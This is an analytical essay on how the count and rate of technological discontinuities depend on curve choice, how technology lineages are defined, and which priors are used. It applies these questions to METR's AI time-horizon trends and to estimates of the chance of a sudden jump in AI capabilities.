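An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a record of these horizons. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the longest horizon had been doubling about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

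Suppose a new model has eight times the horizon of the previous record holder, which came out six months earlier. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so the starting date determines how surprising the model is:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | New model is ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | less than 3 months |

None of these comes close to ten years. On the slowest of the three trends, a ten-year jump would require a horizon about 400,000 times the expected length. If the expected horizon were one hour, the model would have to complete tasks that take a person about 200 working years. Under AI Impacts' thresholds, a count of jumps in this metric would almost certainly be zero, however abruptly the models improved.

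The horizons also depend on a statistical model. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) discusses this sensitivity, and a correction that month lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would equal about two months of progress on the trend since 2019 and one month on the trend since 2024, which is small compared with the effect of the starting date.

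The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A model that adds 15 points in a year is on trend at the new rate but almost a year early at the old one. If Epoch picked April 2024 because the data seemed to bend there, the stricter standard for unknown dates applies. A better test is whether the faster rate lasted. A later analysis of the same index suggests that it did, with growth of 14 points a year since September 2024 (Epoch AI, September 2026).

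Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, questioned the shape of METR's trend rather than its starting date. They fitted a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and later levels off, to 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid and placed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow down, far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, before the last models in the data were released. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and did not claim that progress would stop.

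The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the two fits are not directly comparable, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The sigmoid has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizon itself, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 20% is 36 seconds for a model with a three-minute horizon and 32 minutes for one with a 160-minute horizon. After squaring, the second error counts nearly 3,000 times as much. The sigmoid was therefore chosen mostly for how well it matched the newest models.

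Later models have exceeded the simple sigmoid, which fitted the old data best but predicted the next few months poorly. A sigmoid is at half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the proposed inflection, had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table, so a curve passing near it would level off at about seven hours or less. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours.

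Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model that has held up better. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for the reasoning abilities that developers began to train explicitly in 2024. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In their fit, basic ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results can't distinguish between the two. Later results may not distinguish between them either, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

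Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds to the general argument that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. It accepts that this is true, because nothing can grow forever, but calls it an annoying talking point. The practical difficulty is that early data contain almost no information about when the levelling off will begin. Long before its inflection point, a sigmoid with final height *L*, growth rate *r* and inflection date *t*₀ is approximately

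> *L* × e^(*r* × (*t* − *t*₀))

Doubling *L* and delaying the inflection by ln 2 ÷ *r* years leaves this expression unchanged. Two sigmoids with very different ceilings can therefore look identical in the early data. An exponential requires no guess about the ceiling, and it is usually the safer short-term forecast unless there is independent evidence of a limit.

One forum post also bent METR's trend the other way. It fitted a hyperbola, in which the horizon becomes infinite on a date in the near future, and claimed that this fit better than the exponential. A critic replied that the post contained a serious error and that the correct conclusion was the opposite. As with the Navy's ships, a hyperbola makes any recent jump look small because it predicts an even bigger one soon.

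### Reporting every reasonable fit

Researchers can't avoid choosing a curve, but they can show how much the choice matters. Four of the events behind AI Impacts' large robust jumps already show the difference between two ordinary curves:

| Event | Multiple of previous record | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | about 2,000 | about 3 million years | about 5,600 years |
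| Great Eastern (capacity) | 6 | about 1,790 years | 416 years |
| Superconductor of 1987 | 3 | 140 years | about 41 years |
| George Washington Bridge | 1.9 | 132 years | 54 years |

(The exponential figure for the superconductor uses the growth from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 in 1986. The figures for nuclear weapons use rounded data, which is why the exponential one differs from AI Impacts' 7,000.)

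Nuclear weapons and the Great Eastern are large jumps on both curves, while the superconductor and the bridge are large only on a straight line. Treating those two as moderate would leave 10 of the 38 trends (26%) with a large robust jump. Accepting the cubic hyperbola for ships as well would remove two more, leaving 8 (21%).

Researchers would need to limit which fits count as reasonable, because a flexible enough curve can remove any jump. They could choose a short list in advance, such as linear, exponential and one accelerating curve, each with two or three starting dates. They would then keep only the fits that predicted the last few records before the jump fairly well. That rule would probably exclude the exponential for the bridge, because growth had been slowing for decades.

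For each event, researchers could publish the full range of jump sizes and the number of fits on which the jump exceeds 100 years. They could then report two headline figures, the share of trends with a jump that is large on every reasonable fit and the share with a jump that is large on at least one.

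## Deciding afterwards what counts as one technology

Researchers can try every reasonable curve and still get a misleading answer if they group the wrong devices together. AI Impacts' record for crossing the Atlantic combines ships and aeroplanes, and it jumps by 351 years in 1919. A record of aeroplanes alone has no jump that year. Whoever decides which devices form one *technology lineage* usually already knows which of them succeeded.

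### From liners to a bomber

AI Impacts included any vehicle that carried a person across the Atlantic or could have done so. Its fastest known crossings between Columbus and 1841 come from a database of slave-ship voyages. The record holders from 1841 to 1909 are all passenger liners in regular service. The next record holder is a modified bomber that John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in 1919 at an average of 106 knots (122 miles per hour).

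The liners had reached about 30 miles per hour by 1909. A jump of 351 years implies that their record had been rising by only about a quarter of a mile per hour each year:

> (122 − 30) ÷ 0.255 − 10 ≈ 351 years

The Wright brothers' aeroplane had a small lead, having matched that speed six years earlier. But Grace notes that its 30 miles per hour was a top speed, while the liners' figures are averages over thousands of miles. She thinks the aeroplane would probably not have been ahead at all if both were measured the same way.

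Aeroplanes then improved for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. The earliest flights covered hundreds of feet, and crossing the ocean in one hop required about 1,600 miles, more than 9,000 times as far. Meanwhile, speed rose from 30 to 122 miles per hour, or by 5.75 a year on average. Each year, aeroplanes gained about 5.5 miles per hour on ships, which was worth some 21.5 years of progress at the ships' slow rate. The jump was therefore

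> 6 + 16 × 21.5 ≈ 350 years

If aeroplanes had gained speed at a steady rate, the size of the jump would have depended on when they acquired the range:

| Year in which aeroplanes could cross | Speed | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 30 mph | 6 years |
| 1908 | 59 mph | 114 years |
| 1914 | 93 mph | 243 years |
| 1919 | 122 mph | 351 years |

If aeroplane range had improved faster, the jump would have been smaller, because aeroplanes would have qualified for the record while they were still slow. The 351 years therefore mostly measure how long aeroplanes lacked the range to qualify. AI Impacts' separate record for airspeed has no discontinuity in that period.

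The jump also depends on what counts as a crossing. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew had flown across in several hops. That journey took more than ten days, according to Grace. Steamships needed only about six by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. If crossings with stops counted, the first aeroplane crossing would have been slower than a ship.

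A researcher could instead count only regular passenger service, as the liner records do. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* describes the first landplane service, which began in 1945 with 12 passengers. Flying boats had previously carried a tiny number of rich and important people. If we exclude the flying boats and assume that the 1945 service averaged 174 knots, the speed of a German airliner that crossed in 1938, the service was about 630 years ahead of the ships. The stricter rule makes the jump 26 years later and nearly twice as large.

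### A missile that could not arrive slowly

The intercontinental missile entered the record for military payloads in a similar way. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7 of 1957 travelled at about 10,000 knots and was roughly 500 years ahead of the trend. The speed is uncertain, but AI Impacts is confident that the jump was at least 100 years. A smaller jump would require a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots, and at that speed the missile would have come down within 300 kilometres.

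A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees needs a horizontal speed of

> √(*g* × range ÷ 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this gives about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's own estimate of 7,000. No ballistic missile could have crossed the Atlantic at the speed of an aeroplane and then improved gradually.

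The German V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles, which by the same formula implies a horizontal speed of about 2,400 knots. It was more than eight times as fast as the Lockheed Constellation, the airliner that set the Atlantic record a year later, and lacked only the range to cross the Atlantic. From the V-2 to the R-7, rockets became roughly four times as fast in 13 years, which is quick but far short of 500 years of progress at once.

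Grace pointed out that the jump was not inevitable, since aeroplanes could have improved as fast as rockets did. But the V-2 supports her view that people could have seen it coming. She suspected that in the records for altitude and land speed, rockets had also started out behind older technologies and then overtaken them, and she listed how often this happens as an open question.

### How the count changes if each device has its own trend

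Five of the 12 trends with a large robust jump depend on joining different kinds of device:

| Trend | Old device | New device | If the new device has its own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger speed across the Atlantic | Ship | Aeroplane | No jump in 1919 |
| Military payload speed | Ship, then aeroplane | Aeroplane, then missile | Probably no large jump |
| Message speed | Ship | Telegraph cable | Too few earlier cables to draw a trend |
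| Explosive power per kilogram | Chemical explosive | Nuclear weapon | A first appearance, which AI Impacts excludes |
| Superconductor temperature | Mostly metals and alloys | Cuprate | Only one earlier cuprate |

Separating them would lower the share of trends with a large robust jump from 32% to 18%, or seven of the 38. The remaining jumps come from the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge.

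The superconductors show how debatable such a division can be. They all lose their electrical resistance, which is a good reason to put them on one graph. But physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, so a researcher could also argue that the cuprates were a new kind of technology.

Giving every device its own trend would be a poor general rule, because it treats the most important breakthroughs as first appearances and then ignores them. Gradual improvement in rockets does not reduce the danger to a city within range of a missile. A trend defined by what people want done, such as getting a payload across an ocean, is better for judging how suddenly the world changed, while the new device's own record is more useful for judging whether an attentive person could have seen the change coming.

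### Describing progress or simulating a forecast

Rick Korzekwa, one of the main researchers on AI Impacts' count, drew a related distinction between describing how progress happened and finding out how well people would have predicted it at the time. Both tasks usually involve drawing the same line through the same records, but they sometimes give different answers.

The Atlantic flight is one of his examples. Liners kept getting faster after 1919, and their later records show that steamship progress was linear. At that rate, ships would have needed about 500 years to match the flight. A forecaster in 1919 did not have the later records and could reasonably have thought that progress was exponential. An exponential curve through the liner records of 1884 (18.6 knots) and 1909 (about 26 knots) puts the flight only about 95 years ahead, which would make it a moderate discontinuity.

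Korzekwa's second example is the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. By AI Impacts' method, it was nearly as big an advance over the 1858 cable as that cable had been over ships. But the 1858 cable had worked extremely badly, while the new one performed about as well as other good cables of its time. A forecaster would have learned little from a trend line through ships and one bad cable, and would have done better to ask how soon somebody could get a normal cable working and who would pay for it.

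Grace's account of the project suggests that a forecaster could have answered those questions fairly well. The public lost confidence in the project after 1858, and its promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough money to revive it until 1864. In 1865 the Great Eastern laid more than 1,000 miles of cable before it snapped. Field then set up a new company to try again. By early 1866, anyone following the news would have known that a working cable might be only months away.

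In this example, a researcher also has to choose which cables to include in the lineage. If they left out the 1858 cable because it soon failed, the 1866 cable would get credit for the whole advance over ships. The share of trends with a jump would stay the same, but the large robust jumps would come from nine events instead of ten.

Korzekwa also noted that a modern researcher can combine information that nobody had in one place at the time. Builders in different parts of the world may not have known about each other's tallest buildings or longest bridges. Governments also kept secrets, and plausibly nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes. A jump from one known record to the next may therefore have seemed larger or smaller to people at the time than it does now.

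AI Impacts mostly chose to describe past progress rather than simulate forecasts. Korzekwa thought that descriptions were easier to reuse and to compare across technologies, and that simulating a forecast would require guessing what an imaginary person would have believed. These are good reasons to start with description, but a base rate of jumps is meant to help forecasters, who have to choose a lineage before they know how it continues. They need to know how often a forecast made in advance would have failed, and the share of jumps in completed histories is only a substitute for that.

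### How a breakthrough acquires ancestors

Later writers can also make a breakthrough look gradual by identifying earlier work as its predecessors. In a discussion of Sempere's 50 technologies, one commenter proposed a jump in cryptography in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. The commenter said it had not been clear before then that this was possible.

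Another commenter replied that Ralph Merkle had already shown that it was. In Merkle's scheme, one person sends a large number of puzzles and the other picks one at random and solves it. If each does about a million steps of work, an eavesdropper needs roughly a trillion. That advantage is real but modest by the standards of cryptography. Merkle's scheme would be an intermediate point on a graph of how much harder the eavesdropper has to work, making the advance of 1976 less abrupt.

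According to the second commenter, both Merkle and Diffie deny the common claim that Merkle's puzzles inspired Diffie and Hellman. Merkle had not yet published his puzzles, and Diffie did not know about them. He knew only that someone called Merkle was convinced the problem had a solution. Diffie was certain it had none, and the disagreement bothered him until he found a solution.

Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had also found a solution in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. A historian writing in 1990 would therefore have left them out, while one writing today would probably put them first. GCHQ and Merkle both belong in a record of the best technology in existence, but not in an account of what a well-read cryptographer could have predicted in 1975, because their work was not in print then.

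### Definitions that guarantee the result

Management researchers have had a similar problem with theories about how new technologies replace old ones. One popular theory held that a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one, improves along an S-shaped curve, crosses the old one's curve once and ends up performing better. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis objected that the evidence was scattered and that some definitions were circular. If researchers call a technology radical because it overtook its rival, they are bound to find that radical technologies overtake their rivals.

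Sood and Tellis instead defined a technology by the scientific principle behind it. Under this rule, cathode-ray and liquid-crystal monitors are separate technologies, regardless of which sells better. They followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that a single S-curve did not describe them. Performance tended to stay level for long periods and then improve sharply. The curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or not at all.

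In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) hid the last five years of data for each of 25 technologies in six markets and compared nine ways of predicting the hidden data. One was the exponential curve behind Moore's law, the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. They point out that a rule like this is easy to confirm in hindsight if nobody fixes the interval in advance. Over ten years, doubling every year gives about a thousandfold improvement, while doubling every 18 months gives about a hundredfold.

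Their own model, Step And Wait, predicts the size of the next improvement and how long it will take to arrive. Apart from some adjustments for factors such as the number of competitors, its forecast of the next step is a weighted average of the technology's own past steps and the typical step in other technologies. For example, suppose the evidence from other technologies counts as much as four of the technology's own steps, and the typical step elsewhere is 10 points. If a technology has taken one step of 60 points, the forecast for its next step is

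> (4 × 10 + 1 × 60) ÷ 5 = 20 points

After four steps of 60 points, the forecast would be 35. For a completely new technology, the model relies entirely on the other technologies, much as a forecaster relies on a base rate. Sood and colleagues report that it predicted the hidden years better than the traditional curves did.

This is good evidence that progress can be uneven even within a lineage whose boundary does not depend on what later succeeded. It is weaker evidence about jumps in AI Impacts' sense, because Sood and colleagues counted any improvement, however small, as a step. They also measured each technology against its own first year, which excludes jumps from one technology to another, such as from ships to aeroplanes.

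Two of the researchers' rules for handling data could also have affected the result. When sources disagreed about a year, the researchers chose the value that better fit the rest of the series, which would tend to smooth out real jumps. When a year had no record, they filled it in if later data showed that performance had not changed, but treated it as missing if performance had changed. This keeps the level periods and discards some years in which a technology may have been improving gradually, so progress could look more abrupt than it was.

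Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined a more famous theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, had argued that successful firms often improve their products beyond what customers need, and then lose to a cheaper or simpler technology that they could have adopted themselves. He illustrated this with 77 cases in two books. King and Baatartogtokh divided the theory into four elements:

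- the established firms were steadily improving their products
- the improvements went beyond what customers needed
- the firms had the ability to respond to the newcomer but did not use it
- the firms then struggled because of the newcomer

They consulted 79 experts on the industries involved and found that only seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, had all four elements. The theory could still have been right about many of the individual elements, since if each were present in 55% of cases, independently of the others, all four would occur together in about 9%. But Christensen had chosen these cases as illustrations, so the fit should have been unusually good. The experts also knew how each case had turned out, but they judged separate statements about an industry, which is harder to do loosely than recognising a familiar pattern.

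Researchers counting technological jumps could use this method. They could ask specialists whether the aeroplane and the ocean liner carried the same customers, relied on the same engineering knowledge and competed for the same investment at a given date, rather than whether the two belong together. For 1919, the answer to all three questions would mostly be no.

### Drawing boundaries from patents

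Patents can be used to define lineages without relying on anyone's memory, since patent offices sort inventions into classes and inventors cite earlier work. But the classes can reflect hindsight. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (François Lafond and Daniel Kim, 2019) showed that the patent office regularly creates new classes and moves old patents into them. A history based on today's classes looks very different from one based on the classes that existed at the time. Reclassified patents also tend to have more citations, so the problem is probably worst for important inventions.

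Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues used the text of American patents instead in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021). Under their measure, a patent is a breakthrough if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Nobody can calculate this on the day of the invention, because it requires later patents. The comparison with earlier patents doesn't require them. Researchers could group all the patents granted before 1914 by their wording to get boundaries between technologies that don't depend on what happened in 1919.

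Neither study tried to count the kind of jumps AI Impacts looked for. But for modern, patentable technologies, researchers could use patent text to check how much a count depends on how they chose to group technologies.

### Scoring forecasts with boundaries fixed in advance

The most direct test would be to fix the lineages before a possible jump and see whose forecasts turn out better. For past technologies, researchers could choose a date, gather only sources from before it, and list which devices compete for a record and which might join them. In early 1914, such a list for Atlantic crossings would have included aeroplanes, because the Daily Mail newspaper was already offering a large prize for flying across. The forecasters would have to work on obscure technologies, since they would already know what happened to famous ones like aeroplanes. For current technologies, they could publish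 their lists now and wait for the results.

The test must include newcomers that never arrived. In hindsight, it seems obvious that a forecaster should have watched aeroplanes and rockets, but many other devices must have improved quickly for a while and then stalled. Suppose one forecaster looks only at the established technology and always gives a newcomer a 2% chance of taking the record within ten years. Another watches the newcomers and gives each of them 50%. A common way of scoring them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

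| Share of newcomers that take the record | Forecaster who says 2% | Forecaster who says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Watching newcomers indiscriminately is worthwhile only if more than about 26% of them succeed. A forecaster who could tell aeroplanes from the failures would do better than either. AI Impacts' trends can't show whether anyone could have done so, because they omit devices that never broke a record.

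## From a count to a probability

Even if everyone accepted AI Impacts' choice of trends, metrics and curves, its count would give different probabilities for different questions. A forecaster could ask how likely a jump is over the whole history of a trend, in the next year, at the next record or at a particular level of performance. The same data give answers ranging from 0.1% to 32%.

### Four answers from one dataset

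AI Impacts calculated four rates for large robust jumps:

| Question | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| How many trends ever have one? | 32% | 100% |
| How likely is one in a given year? | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| How likely is a new data point to be one? | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| How much of all progress comes from them? | 14% | 38% |

A single trend can produce very different rates, depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per record. The series for the longest bridge runs from 27 BC to 1998 and has about 20 records, of which only the George Washington Bridge made a large robust jump. That is a rate of 0.05% per year (one jump in about 2,000 years) or 5% per record (one in about 20). The bridge added 503 metres to the record, about a quarter of its total gain over the period.

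Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of a large robust jump in some new trend over the next ten years. The 32% is no help, because it covers whole histories of very different lengths. The next two rates give

> by years: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%
>
> by data points, with one a year: 1 − 0.986¹⁰ ≈ 13%

The second answer is so much higher because it assumes a new record every year. The two answers would agree if records came about 14 years apart.

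Neither rate suits a busy modern field very well. The yearly rate includes long periods when little was happening or nobody kept records. The rate per data point comes partly from sparse series, in which each record tends to be a bigger advance. The airspeed series, by contrast, had about 60 records by 1956, and none was a large jump. Using only recent years would be better. Eleven of the 14 large robust jumps came after 1800. If the 38 trends covered an average of 100 years each after that date, 11 jumps would amount to about 0.3% a year for each trend, or 3% in ten years.

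The 14% applies to levels of progress rather than periods of time. If we pick a level at random between a trend's lowest and highest values, the chance that the trend passed that level during a jump equals the share of progress that came from jumps. Grace accordingly describes the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arises in a large robust discontinuity. (On a logarithmic scale, it is 16%.) This is the closest of the four to the question people ask about AI, which is whether it will reach human ability during a jump.

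### Why the yearly rate can be 0.1% or 0.02%

Averaging the trends' separate rates gives short series a lot of influence. The superconductor series covers only 82 years and contains one large robust jump, which gives a rate of 1.2% a year. In an average over 38 trends, this series would contribute about 0.03 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

AI Impacts also reports a pooled rate of 0.02%, but one series, the altitude record, dominates it. That record begins with an estimate for 350,000 BC and supplies more than four fifths of the roughly 400,000 years in the pool.

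The pooled rate also seems to cover jumps of every size, unlike the 0.1%:

> all discontinuities: 88 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 0.02%
>
> large robust ones: 14 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 0.004%

On a like-for-like basis, pooling therefore gives a rate nearly 30 times lower than averaging, not five times lower. Neither pooled figure is suitable for forecasting a modern technology, because almost all of the years come from the Stone Age.

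### How much 38 trends can tell us

A small sample can mislead even if nobody chose it with jumps in mind. Forecasters often deal with this using the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that every possible rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the start. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the resulting estimate after *S* successes in *T* trials as

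> (*S* + 1) ÷ (*T* + 2)

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, so an event that has never happened still gets a probability above zero.

The same assumption also gives a range. The calculation starts with a flat curve over all possible rates, and each observed case makes some rates more plausible and others less so. After *S* successes and *F* failures, the result is a *beta distribution* with parameters *S* + 1 and *F* + 1. For the main counts, it gives:

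| Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' trends with a large robust jump, 12 of 38 | 32.5% | 19% to 48% |
| Sempere's technologies with a big jump, 12 of 50 | 25% | 14% to 38% |
| Sempere's estimate for large robust jumps, 4 of 50 | 9.6% | 3% to 19% |

The first interval is too narrow because many of the 38 trends overlap. If they contain only as much information as 21 independent cases, one for each area, and the share stays at 32%, the interval widens to about 16% to 53%. The last interval is also too narrow because Sempere assumed the four large robust jumps rather than observing them.

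All these intervals account only for chance. The same counts would give the same intervals whether the researchers had picked cases at random or searched for abrupt graphs. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the interval without removing the selection bias from the estimate.

Laplace's flat starting assumption matters little when there are 12 successes but a great deal when there are none. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses the well-known result that, after *n* cases without an exception, the rule gives only a 50% chance that the next *n* + 1 will also have none. If researchers had examined 49 technologies and found no jumps, the rule would still give even odds of at least one jump in the next 50. Many scholars, including Laplace, recognised early on that the rule did not apply where people had relevant background knowledge.

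### Technologies that are still waiting

Sempere estimated a yearly rate from how long technologies took to make their first big jump. The average time from a technology's first mention to that jump was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of roughly 0.1% a year. He remarked that this was very close to AI Impacts' rate, but the match is a coincidence, because he averaged only technologies that had jumped, while AI Impacts included trends that had not.

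He thought 1,055 years was misleading because the histories of printing, aluminium and aviation go back millennia. He therefore left out printing, whose jump he dated to 1450, and counted each wait from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. The 11 remaining waits were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. They average 88 years, which implies about a 1% chance of a jump each year.

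This rate applies only to technologies that jumped. It leaves out the years that the other 38 technologies in his sample have gone without a jump, so it overstates how often technologies in general jump.

Sevilla and Erdil show how to include an unfinished wait, using earthquakes in Chile of at least magnitude 8. There were such earthquakes in 2010, 2014 and 2015, and by 2022 there had been none for seven years. If the yearly rate is λ, the likelihood of this record is

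> λe^(−4λ) × λe^(−λ) × e^(−7λ)

The first two terms stand for completed gaps of four years and one year. The last is the chance of seven quiet years, and it has no λ in front because no earthquake ended that gap. The best-fitting rate is the number of completed gaps divided by the total years of waiting, which is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17% a year. Ignoring the seven quiet years would give 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

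For Sempere's technologies, the completed waits add up to 969 years. The result depends on how long the other 38 have waited since 1750 or their own beginnings:

| Average wait so far of the other 38 | Total years of waiting | Big jumps per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 4,769 | 0.23% |
| 150 years | 6,669 | 0.16% |
| 200 years | 8,569 | 0.13% |

The true average is probably towards the bottom of the table, because the sample includes old technologies such as glass, paper and candles, which existed for the full 270 years. If a third of big jumps are large and robust, the rate for those is between about 0.04% and 0.08% a year.

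Sempere allowed for the technologies without a jump in a different way. He gave a technology a 10% chance of ever making a large robust jump, multiplied this by 1% a year if it does, and got 0.1% a year. That is a little higher than the figures above, but not unreasonable for a young technology. It should fall as a technology ages, because a long wait suggests that the technology is not one of those that jump. After 100 years without a jump, the 10% would drop to

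> (0.10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.90) ≈ 4%

and the yearly rate to about 0.04%. Sempere also warned that the chance may not be constant. There may be a minimum wait after an invention, or jumps may be more common in the inventor's own generation than later.

Sempere then raised his estimate of the probability that AI will jump to 30%, with a 2% chance per year if it does. This raises the probability of a jump within ten years from about 1% to 5.5%. To justify going from 10% to 30%, the evidence would have to be nearly four times as likely in a world where AI will jump as in one where it won't. Sempere mentioned only that GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models, which Shah disputed. Sempere said that he was not adjusting "in a principled way" but drawing on his experience as a forecaster, and that more thought might change the numbers substantially. He added that they might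 apply only while humans are doing the research.

### From 24% to under 5%

Rohin Shah went in the opposite direction from the same data. He accepted 24% as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but put the chance of the jump that people fear from AI below 5%. His route combines one step that is mostly arithmetic with several that are judgements:

| Step | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
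| The jump must come around human-level ability, not just at some time | Mostly arithmetic | Lower |
| People have worked on AI for about 60 years, with a lot of effort | Judgement with some evidence | Lower |
| Nobody can point to a likely cause of a jump | Judgement | Lower |
| The feared jump is much larger than Sempere's big ones | Judgement | Lower |
| Shah may be wrong, and the future is hard to predict | Judgement | Higher |

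Shah did not put a number on each step. For the first, he said only that 5% for one region of the curve is easily compatible with 24% for the whole. If a jump were equally likely in each of five regions, the chance for one region would be 24% ÷ 5, or just under 5%. But a big jump can cover more than a fifth of a trend. In trends with a large robust jump, such jumps account for 38% of all progress. Using that share gives

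> 24% × 38% ≈ 9%

The first step alone may therefore not bring the probability down to 5%. The other steps would need to cut the odds by about half to reach 5%, and by a factor of ten to reach 1%.

The judgement about effort has the most support, although the evidence is thin. Shah expects fewer jumps where people have already found the easy improvements. In an earlier discussion of Sempere's results, in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that several of AI Impacts' jumps had come from sudden increases in investment, and raised the possibility of a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Shah estimated that such a project in the United States, begun five years before, would cost about $1 trillion, when the leading AI projects cost around $100 million. That is a 10,000-fold increase, but at the rate computing for AI had been growing, it would put the project slightly less than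 four years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Shah thought that if past jumps did come from sudden investment, a jump in AI was less likely, since he was fairly confident that investment in AI would not jump in the near future.

The lack of a known cause is harder to assess. Shah thought that people could have predicted the jumps from nuclear weapons and spaceflight, which would make the lack of a similar argument about AI informative. He admitted that this might be hindsight. Also, a jump that nobody can foresee would have no visible cause beforehand.

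Shah had in mind a jump as extreme as going from no destroyed cities to a destroyed planet, which intuitively seemed to him far larger than anything in Sempere's table. But he acknowledged that AI may matter so much more than most technologies that an ordinary jump in some underlying trend would have an enormous effect. He gave higher odds to less extreme versions, such as the world economy doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four years.

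He thought his reasons together would put his estimate far below 5% if he ignored the possibility of being wrong. His final 5% therefore depends at least as much on how far he trusts his own argument as on Sempere's 24%.

### A starting point that is not flat

Tom Davidson dealt with a similar shortage of good reference classes when he estimated how soon someone might develop AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He first applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, counting each year as a failed trial. The rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

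Davidson thought this was far too high, because the rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and monthly trials raise the ten-year chance to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the same problem with two seismologists who have recorded a decade without earthquakes. The first treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet, while the second treats it as ten yearly trials and finds 52%.

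Sevilla and Erdil's solution is a rule that does not depend on how anyone divides up time. After *T* years without an event, the chance of none in the next *t* years is

> 1 ÷ (1 + *t* ÷ *T*)

They warn that it will still perform poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Davidson's solution is to choose the probability for the first trial using common sense and reference classes. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior*, because it uses some information but leaves out direct evidence about how close researchers are. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance of success in the next trial is

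> 1 ÷ (*N* + *n* ÷ *v*)

where *v* is a number of "virtual successes" that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/1,100 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/200 if *v* is 1 and to 1/110 if *v* is 10. Davidson found the first change too large and the last too small, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

The same method can give a prior for a jump. Take a technology that has gone 50 years without one, and compare three estimates for the next ten years:

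| Method | Chance of a jump in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule with yearly trials | 16% |
| Sevilla and Erdil's rule | 17% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1,000, with one virtual success | 0.9% |

The first two methods use only the 50 quiet years. The third also uses the evidence from other technologies that jumps are rare, and the 50 quiet years barely change its estimate. A forecaster who ignores the base rate can therefore get a far higher estimate than one who uses it, even though ignoring it looks more neutral.

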